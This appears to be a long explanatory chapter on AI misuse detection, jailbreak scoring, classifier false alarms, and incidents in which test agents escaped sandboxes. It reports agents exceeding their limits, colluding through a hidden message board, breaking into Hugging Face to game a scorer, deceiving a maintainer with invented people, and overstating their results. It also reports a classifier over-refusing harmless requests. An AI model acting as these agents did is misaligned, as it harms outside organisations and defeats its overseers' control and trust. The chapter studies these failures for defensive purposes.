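Safeguards don't work equally well in every language. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated 520 harmful requests and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Fewer than 1% of the requests succeeded in English, compared with 53% in Zulu. An attacker who could try each request in four languages with little training text, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, succeeded with 79%. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since, so these figures don't describe current models, but they show that good results in English are poor evidence that safeguards work in Zulu.

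Several governments' safety institutes, including Singapore's, later tested two models with downloadable weights in ten languages, among them Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, and described the exercise in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The AI systems that graded the answers also varied in reliability, so a developer that grades its tests automatically may not notice when a safeguard fails in a language such as Telugu.

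Local experts should check a sample of the grades and write some test questions themselves. A request translated from English won't contain the slang that drug dealers use in Nairobi or the name of the payment app that local fraudsters prefer. Experts should also try harmless questions, because a filter that handles a dialect poorly may block a nurse who asks about an overdose.

### One testing firm and four developers

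Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, runs simulated cyberattacks to find out what unreleased models can do. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the open internet during its tests and entered the systems of real organisations.

Irregular built the test environment. Its engineers invented a company for the models to attack, but the name matched a real website that their background check had missed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that the environment also had unintended internet access. Anthropic wrote the instructions to its models, and these described an offline simulation because of the misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that both companies could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", Griffin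 and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, cites human error and time pressure in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. His company usually has two or three days for a round of tests.

Anthropic found the problem first. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs, identified three incidents by 24 July, and told Irregular on 27 July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports instead that Irregular told all four developers. Anthropic's account is more convincing because it gives dates, and Irregular says it contained the problem after working on it with a customer.

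| Developer | Who found out | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Real organisations entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July | Three |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it | 29 July | 4 August | One |
| Meta | Irregular told it | Late July | 5 August | One |
| Google | Irregular told it | Late July | 18 September | Three |

Google's tests had taken place in May. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think the hacks required public disclosure. The company had notified authorities and made sure the three victims knew, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, but it confirmed the case publicly only after The Wall Street Journal took it up. The victims didn't need a public announcement to learn of the hacks, but without one,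 outsiders spent about seven weeks judging the problem from three developers' cases when there were four.

There may be more incidents than those disclosed. In August, Irregular declined to say whether the flaw had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular regards the disclosures as one issue. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause doesn't make the break-ins a single incident. For the victims, he is right, because each break-in did separate damage.

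The shared cause matters more for prevention. Constantin argues that one misconfigured test environment points to poor supplier management, whereas four separate escapes would reveal more about the models. Better checks on Irregular could have prevented all four developers' cases, but they wouldn't have corrected the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on. The problem also isn't limited to one supplier. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes events in October involving another testing firm, Trajectory Labs.

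### What a contract should settle

After these incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it and outside testers agree on a test's scope, isolation, monitoring, stopping conditions and notice of incidents. Contracts with resellers and government customers need similar terms.

Both parties should be able to see complete logs and a record of how the system was set up. Spot checks aren't enough, because Anthropic found incidents in only six of its 141,006 runs, and a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any. The parties should also keep the logs for at least a year. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, and a 60-day limit would have erased those logs before July. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that clients should be able to learn months later whether a faulty set-up affected their tests. If a government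 customer can't share classified logs, the contract could name an official with clearance to review them and report violations.

Notice should be due within perhaps 24 hours of the first serious suspicion. AISI detected unusual activity on 28 July, but OpenAI did not learn that its model was involved until 3 August. A testing firm should also have to warn every client that used the same faulty environment. Confidentiality clauses must leave both parties free to tell victims and authorities.

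Either party should be able to stop a test alone, but restarting it should require both to agree. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of detecting it, and might have taken longer if its staff had needed permission from someone in California. A hospital or ministry that relies on the model every day will want warning before the developer stops the service, so the contract should list the emergencies that justify stopping without warning.

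Each party also needs a named contact who has a deputy and the authority to act at night. Fischer and Presta (2026) recount in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI sent its notice about Australia's Medicare portal to a general public inbox.

Existing law may not settle who is liable. Fischer and Presta point out that the US computer crime statute requires intentional access, so it raises the same question of intent as Singapore's Computer Misuse Act. The contract should therefore specify who compensates victims and require insurance, because a small testing firm may not have enough money to pay what it promised.

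Exit terms should cover the return of credentials, the deletion of customer data and the time each side has to find a replacement. An EU representative's mandate needs exit terms too. If the representative resigns because its client broke the law, the authorities may still want the technical documentation years later, so the mandate should specify who keeps the copy for the rest of the 10-year retention period.

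## Detecting and stopping misuse

An approved customer can still ask a model for something harmful, and a criminal can steal an approved customer's password, so developers also monitor how people use their models. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigations to find and ban 832 accounts for cyber misuse alone.

### One request, from refusal to warning

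As a first safeguard, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so someone who openly asks for a nerve agent recipe normally gets nothing. But a model judges requests mainly by what the user tells it. A user who claims to be a security tester, or who splits the work into small pieces that look harmless, may get help. Developers therefore add classifiers that check requests and answers separately from the model, so that deceiving the model isn't enough.

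In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application, according to the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to change how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such research can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated because it was worried that the application presented the work as civilian while placing it at a military research institute.

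Investigators look for links between a request and other activity, such as shared network addresses or several accounts with the same owner. In one case, they found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks that hid the users' location, and warned other AI companies and government authorities.

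The operator returned within days of the ban. Within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities and had changed its software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator described the task as reducing unnecessary refusals. A ban may only delay a determined operator, and the warning to other companies matters because the operator may already be their customer.

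Some misuse can't be detected from a single conversation. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on its dating apps. These fake people talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks, while the studio advertised the service as fully human. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-playing app, so the deception became clear only when investigators looked at the whole operation.

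A suspicious account history may also implicate the wrong person. In another case from the same report, criminals stole a company's API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The developer has to disable a stolen key quickly, but permanently banning its owner would punish the victim.

### The safety margin

Cybersecurity requests range from clearly safe, such as fixing a broken web page, to clearly dangerous, such as combining several software flaws into an attack. Searching a program for flaws, which both defenders and attackers do, falls in between. Anthropic allows only requests that look very clearly safe. It blocks dangerous and ambiguous requests, and it also blocks some that are probably harmless as what it calls a safety margin.

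The margin is useful because classifiers make mistakes. If the classifier slightly misjudges a request, or a jailbreak gets slightly past it, the request that gets through will probably be one of the harmless ones in the margin. Anthropic says this happened with the bypass that led to the Fable 5 order.

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model, and users soon complained. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that nearly every session on the account of Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 on the first turn, including one where he typed only "hello!". A single bug report can't show how often this happened to others, but it does show that the margin can most disrupt the work of people who protect public health.

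False alarms in biology extend beyond odd cases like this one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company expected many of them and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic's help page advises against using Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research and drug development, since the classifiers block a large fraction of questions on subjects such as virology and drug design. The fallback model can still answer many of these questions, which may be enough for a student, but a drug company that pays for the best available model may lose its reason for buying access.

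Some evidence suggests that strict classifiers also limit harm. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals. All the exchanges took place on Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help. The company has an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the models' limited abilities make it plausible.

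A wider margin wouldn't solve every problem. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, work that can lead to painkillers as well as poisons. The classifier mostly let them continue because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably tell good intentions from bad ones in such technical work and that access should depend on who the user is, which is a good argument for access tiers.

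### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful requests and 9,999,900 harmless ones. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others:

100 × 0.95 = 95 harmful requests flagged

9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000 harmless requests flagged

95 ÷ (95 + 50,000) ≈ 0.0019, or 0.19%

Only about one in 527 of the classifier's flags is correct. The classifier is accurate by most standards, but harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. Doctors face the same base-rate problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. A developer that banned every flagged user would ban hundreds of innocent people for each guilty one.

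It also couldn't have people read every flag. At 10 minutes each, the day's flags would take more than 8,300 hours, or the full working day of over 1,000 reviewers. A second stage, such as a larger and slower model that reads the whole conversation, reduces the number of flags people have to read. This model would be too expensive to run on all 10 million requests, but not on the 50,000 flagged ones. Suppose the second stage passes on 90% of the harmful requests it receives and only 1% of the harmless ones.

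| Stage | Harmful requests left | Harmless requests left | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the classifier | 95 | About 50,000 | 0.19% |
| After the second stage | About 86 | About 500 | About 15% |

About a dozen reviewers could now read everything that remains. The second stage misses nine or ten harmful requests that the classifier caught, but the developer can still block every request that the classifier flags. The developer needs the second stage to decide whom to investigate or ban, because a mistake there does more damage than one refused answer.

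The calculation assumes that the two stages make different mistakes. If the developer trains both on the same examples, the second may repeat the first one's errors and remove far fewer false alarms. It helps to give the second stage other information, such as the account's history, but a simple count of flags can mislead. A user who sends 50 harmless requests has a 22% chance of at least one false flag. If errors were random, only about one such user in 180,000 would get five or more. But a virologist asks similar questions every day, and a classifier that misjudges one of them will probably misjudge the rest. A virology expert should review the account before the developer closes it.

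A wider safety margin stops more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. By the same arithmetic, if it raised the catch rate from 95% to 99% and the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 2%, the developer would stop four more harmful requests a day and block about 150,000 more harmless ones, or 37,500 for each additional harmful request stopped. That tradeoff may be acceptable for harmful requests about a pandemic virus, but hardly for those about a fake message from a bank. Developers should therefore set the margin separately for each kind of harm.

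### Scoring a jailbreak

In June 2026, Anthropic, Amazon and the US government had no common scale for deciding how serious the Fable 5 bypass was. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one reaches only the safety margin or slightly beyond, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it also began drafting a severity score based on four measures:

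| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak speeds up even experts considerably |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow tasks | It works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

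The first two measures describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. A technique that makes a model name one known flaw after 40 attempts would score low on most of them. A prompt on a public forum that immediately produces working attacks on many kinds of systems would score high on all four. The proposed scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to disable power grids, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a round-the-clock team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports.

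Two of the scores can change without any change to the jailbreak. Discoverability can go from low to high as soon as somebody posts the prompt, so a developer shouldn't postpone a repair because the score is low. Capability gain falls as rival models improve, so developers could excuse their own jailbreaks by citing each other, as they can with safety frameworks. A developer that scores its own model also has an incentive to choose a comparison that makes the gain look small.

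A jailbreak's score depends heavily on the choice of measures. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a rival to Anthropic's proposal, scores a technique from 0 to 10, with 25% of the weight on the share of developers affected and 15% on the share of models. The rest depends on how well the technique adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that works on every model tested therefore gets four points from the first two measures, regardless of how dangerous its answers are. Under Anthropic's proposal, the number of companies affected doesn't raise the score by itself. 0DIN's score may be more useful for deciding how many companies to warn, and Anthropic's for deciding how fast one company must act.

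Either score is useful only if researchers report what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises Anthropic for letting anyone submit a Fable 5 cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, and for letting researchers warn other developers about it. Researchers may also publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, and most other developers exclude jailbreaks from such programmes. A researcher who finds a universal jailbreak for biology may therefore have no clear way to report it.

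### Cases across borders

Developers publish some of their investigations in threat reports. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. This count is a poor measure of how common misuse is, because it includes only the networks that OpenAI caught and chose to describe.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam that very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed them to pay for a series of increasingly expensive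 "missions". When a victim had sent as much as he could, the scammers blocked him. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer.

There is strong evidence that these people were scammers. They had ChatGPT analyse their finances and write daily reports on their victims, and some identified themselves as scam workers, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. The evidence about their profits is much weaker. OpenAI estimates that they probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but it relies mainly on the scammers' own messages, which may exaggerate results to impress a boss, and it acknowledges that it can't verify their claims. OpenAI also seems to have converted one payment demand incorrectly, giving 20.5 million rupiah as $12,000 when it was worth about $1,200.

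The same report describes a case in which refusing didn't stop the harm. In October 2025, a user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The plan included sending Japanese politicians fake emails from foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's models. ChatGPT also edited other such reports for the user, probably because editing a report looks like ordinary office work. OpenAI banned the account.

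Investigators found posts online that matched the campaign's hashtag and themes. This supports the user's account but doesn't prove that the user's colleagues wrote the posts. The posts reached few people. The most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and no YouTube video had more than four. The user's reports also described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user is the only source for much of this, although OpenAI matched some of the activity to earlier Chinese campaigns.

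In the third case, the model carried out much of the attack itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, designated GTG-1002, that targeted about 30 organisations in September 2025 and broke into a handful. The operators claimed to be running defensive tests for legitimate security firms. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to copies of Claude and combined the results. No single task revealed the purpose, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

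Over ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. Banning the first account immediately may warn the attackers before investigators find the others, but waiting gives the attackers more time to steal. Anthropic's approach was a reasonable compromise given that the attackers were already inside several organisations.

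Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the number, speed and pattern of the requests. But it could see only what happened on Claude, so it may have missed work that people did elsewhere. Claude's output also overstated its successes and sometimes included passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check it. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state but doesn't publish the technical evidence outsiders would need to confirm this. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public database of attack methods, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus".

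Newer cases are easier to check in some respects. In September 2026, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking espionage operator whose agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products could not detect it. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Two months earlier, Microsoft had published its own report on part of the operation, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft's report makes Anthropic's account more credible, although each company may have seen only part of the campaign.

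Information from other companies can also start an investigation. A tip from WhatsApp led to the discovery of another Cambodian network in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Some of the network's users discussed workers' debts, detention and attempts to escape, so the person typing the scam messages may have been a victim of human trafficking. Developers therefore have reason to give the police the evidence about the organisers, and not to assume that every banned user is a willing criminal.

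Threat reports can also serve the interests of the company that writes them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that posed as Americans and blamed data centres for high electricity prices. OpenAI depends on data centres. The report acknowledges that the campaign drew on existing public concerns and got little attention. The evidence supports banning the fake accounts, but it would be wrong to treat ordinary Americans who make the same complaint as part of a foreign operation.

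### Monitoring and privacy

The investigators in these cases read conversations that the users thought were private. A developer can run a classifier on a request without storing it, but it can't review an account's history if it hasn't kept one. At the end of 2025, OpenAI normally kept API requests and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic could keep a conversation that its classifiers had flagged as a violation for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. Companies revise such terms often, so a customer's current contract may differ.

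Some business customers have an exemption called zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't store their requests and answers after processing them. A law firm or hospital has good reasons to want this, because hackers can't steal records the developer doesn't keep, and no court can order the developer to produce them. In May 2025, for example, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence. The order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention.

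But the exemption also helps people hide misuse. The covert-access platform in the chikungunya case used a zero-retention service, and after the bans its customers kept reaching Claude through partners with the same exemption. Anthropic apparently learned much about the platform because the platform's developers also used Claude outside the exempt channel. Anthropic now argues that it must verify users and retain data to provide safe access to advanced biology.

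This argument is convincing for the most dangerous capabilities but not for all of a model's capabilities. In the base-rate example, a developer that kept every flagged request for two years would accumulate about 36 million harmless ones, many of them about illness or drugs. It should delete a flagged request soon after the second stage or a reviewer clears it, and set a longer retention period for the few that remain suspicious. Customers who want zero retention could have it for ordinary work and give it up for access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities. A company that can't share its records with the developer could store them itself, under a contract that requires it to hand them over in an investigation. This works only if the customer is honest, so it suits a regulated hospital better than an unknown reseller.

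European data protection law permits such monitoring within limits. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a developer may rely on its legitimate interest in preventing abuse, but it must weigh that interest against users' rights. It may collect only the data it needs and keep them only as long as it needs them. The regulation gives extra protection to information about health and political opinions, which people often share with chatbots. It also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing an account probably doesn't affect a casual user that seriously, but it might affect somebody whose income depends on the account, so a person should review a ban in that case.

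People who use an unofficial reseller to avoid a developer's monitoring may end up with less privacy. According to Anthropic, these resellers often save users' conversations without permission, and some sell the conversations to companies that want to train rival models.

Governments may also ask a developer for data it has stored. Police investigating a scam compound have a strong case, because the conversations may identify both organisers and victims. US law lets a provider disclose messages voluntarily in an emergency that threatens somebody's life, but otherwise the authorities generally need a warrant or another legal order. The CLOUD Act may require an American developer to hand over a European user's data, but under Article 48 of the GDPR a foreign order normally has to rest on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, unless the regulation provides another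 basis for the transfer.

Other demands threaten users. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes users whose prompts suggested a link to China's public security system and who asked ChatGPT to propose a system for monitoring what "key persons" posted online. A government with such aims could demand the names of everyone who had asked a chatbot about a protest. The developer should insist on a written order, check whether the authority has jurisdiction, and disclose no more than the law requires. It should also tell the user unless the law forbids it. Employees at an office in that country could be arrested if the developer refuses, so it should decide which records they can access before it opens the office.

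## Detecting and containing uninstructed actions by models

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had given the agents their task and was running them on its own machines, under its own account. It had also switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure what its models could do. The incident therefore involved no customer with bad intentions, which is what misuse investigators look for.

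Misuse classifiers may not help much with uninstructed actions, even when they are on. They are designed to detect harmful requests and answers, but if a person asks an agent to repair one file and it also deletes a folder, the request is harmless and the delete command is routine. A cybersecurity test creates the opposite problem, because the operator has asked for an attack and every step looks like one. In both cases the developer has to compare what the agent did with what it had permission to do, so somebody must have defined the limits beforehand.

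### Safeguards and their gaps

Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. A simple mistake can break this isolation, as when Anthropic and its testing partner misunderstood each other about internet access. A service that many sandboxes share can also break it. OpenAI ran an internal service that supplied the software packages its agents needed, and the agents used it to contact each other and, after finding flaws in it, to reach the internet.

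Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do in the systems it is supposed to use. A purchasing agent, for example, might be able to read prices but not place orders. A developer, however, can restrict only the permissions it grants. The agents that entered Hugging Face used its users' login credentials, which somebody had left exposed on the internet.

Records of an agent's actions help investigators reconstruct what happened, but they help stop an action only if someone reads them in time. They may also have gaps where the agent acted on another company's machines, and an agent with enough access may be able to alter the records.

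In automated review, another model checks the agent's actions and flags or blocks the risky ones. One mode of OpenAI's coding product reviews actions that require elevated permissions, so it can miss harm an agent does with ordinary permissions. The reviewing model may also be too lenient. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the Hugging Face attack, relied on the model GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records. METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

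Developers can also require a person to approve risky actions before the agent takes them, but people can't approve everything. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). At one minute per event, a reviewer would need about 283 hours, or seven working weeks. Developers therefore require approval for only a few actions, which may not include the harmful one.

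OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each security goal. If three controls each miss one unauthorised action in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. In July the failures were related, because the same package service gave the agents both a way to communicate and a way out.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

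The trouble began during training, two months before the attack, when an agent that lacked a file left a note in the package service on 12 May: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents were using the service to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access.

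On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, and OpenAI then discovered that the agents had obtained administrator rights. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the flaw they had used, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Its incident-response leaders still did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

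Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says, more mildly, that with hindsight some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' description fits the 27 June decision better, because the responders had the main facts and let the test continue.

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than a day after the tests resumed, and later that day they set up a new message board. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

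Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live service. OpenAI reports that none of this affected its own customers' data. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

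#### How long discovery took

Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, about eight days after the intrusion began, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity inside its own systems. It began stopping the tests within six hours but did not link them to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, nearly eight weeks after agents first reached the internet through the package service.

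OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company made the estimate knowing what had happened, and an earlier alert might have received the same response as the one in June. Another change addresses the response to alerts more directly. OpenAI expects the responsible teams to pause the activity if they can't establish that a severe alert is false within 30 minutes of receiving it.

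#### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the test, but METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents already had the answers, because they had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of setting up the new board. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check, in which case the agents could have cheated just by submitting the flags they had calculated.

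The two explanations suggest different fixes. If agents attack to steal answers, a developer can keep the answers off systems they might reach. According to METR's account, that would have done little in July. Removing the impossible tasks would probably have helped more, since these first led agents to look for ways to cheat. But it would not have addressed the agents' willingness to help each other. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical. Some took part in experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

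METR's account deserves more weight on the motive, because its investigators traced messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, but it also has limits. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and METR read almost nothing from before 7 July. The assignment was also narrow, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. It excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's response to the attack. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to Sol, one of the two models under investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that, in some drafting decisions, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

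### Anthropic's three breaches

The three break-ins Anthropic found in its test records began with instructions to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told the models they were offline but had set no limits on where they could look.

Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one organisation and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages, and Mythos 5 used the credentials it obtained there to go further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

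The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility and dismissed it, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had received false information about their environment. The false information explains how the breaches began, but it does little to explain why Opus 4.7 carried on. The company is cautiously encouraged that its newest model stopped, but acknowledges that three accidents are not a controlled comparison. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the breach, so they might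 never have found out without Anthropic's search.

### The AISI tests

AISI, the British safety institute, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

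In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, and when somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

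As at OpenAI, agents cooperated without permission. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused the accounts it had created. The difficulty of the tasks again explains part of the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond its task. But agents also went beyond their task in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

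AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, which hides where internet traffic comes from. The team detected it about three days after the behaviour began, through general network monitoring rather than a system designed to watch the test. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
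| Product or test | Internal test | Test with an outside partner | Test by a government institute |
| Instruction | Break into a program through one specified flaw | Find hidden information on a fictional network, without internet access | Solve a cyber challenge, with internet access but no rules for using it |
| Limit crossed | Isolation from the internet, from other agents and from outsiders' systems | Entry into real organisations' systems | Attempts to deceive real people and plant malicious code |
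| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
| Delay | About eight days until OpenAI's alert, nine until it made the connection | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest incident | Up to three days |
| Country affected | United States, where Hugging Face is based; servers in four cloud regions | Not named | Not named in the public summary |

### What the counts can't show about ordinary use

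AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006, or about 0.004%. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times as high, although Mythos 5 was involved in both. Readers can infer little about the models from this difference because Anthropic counted only runs in which a model entered a real organisation's systems, while AISI also counted unsuccessful attempts. AISI's count might be close to zero by Anthropic's standard.

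Neither rate applies to ordinary customers, who rarely ask an agent to attack a computer and whose models run with more safeguards. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the standing instructions and software from its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. But ordinary use involves far more tasks. If customers gave a developer's agents 10 million tasks a day, and one task in a million led to a serious uninstructed action, there would still be 10 such actions a day.

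Small tests can't detect such a low rate. If AISI had found no unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, it could have ruled out only rates above about 2.4%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean runs, assuming the runs are independent. The runs at OpenAI were not independent, because hundreds of agents joined the attack through the same message board. It is debatable whether to count the attack as one incident or 700.

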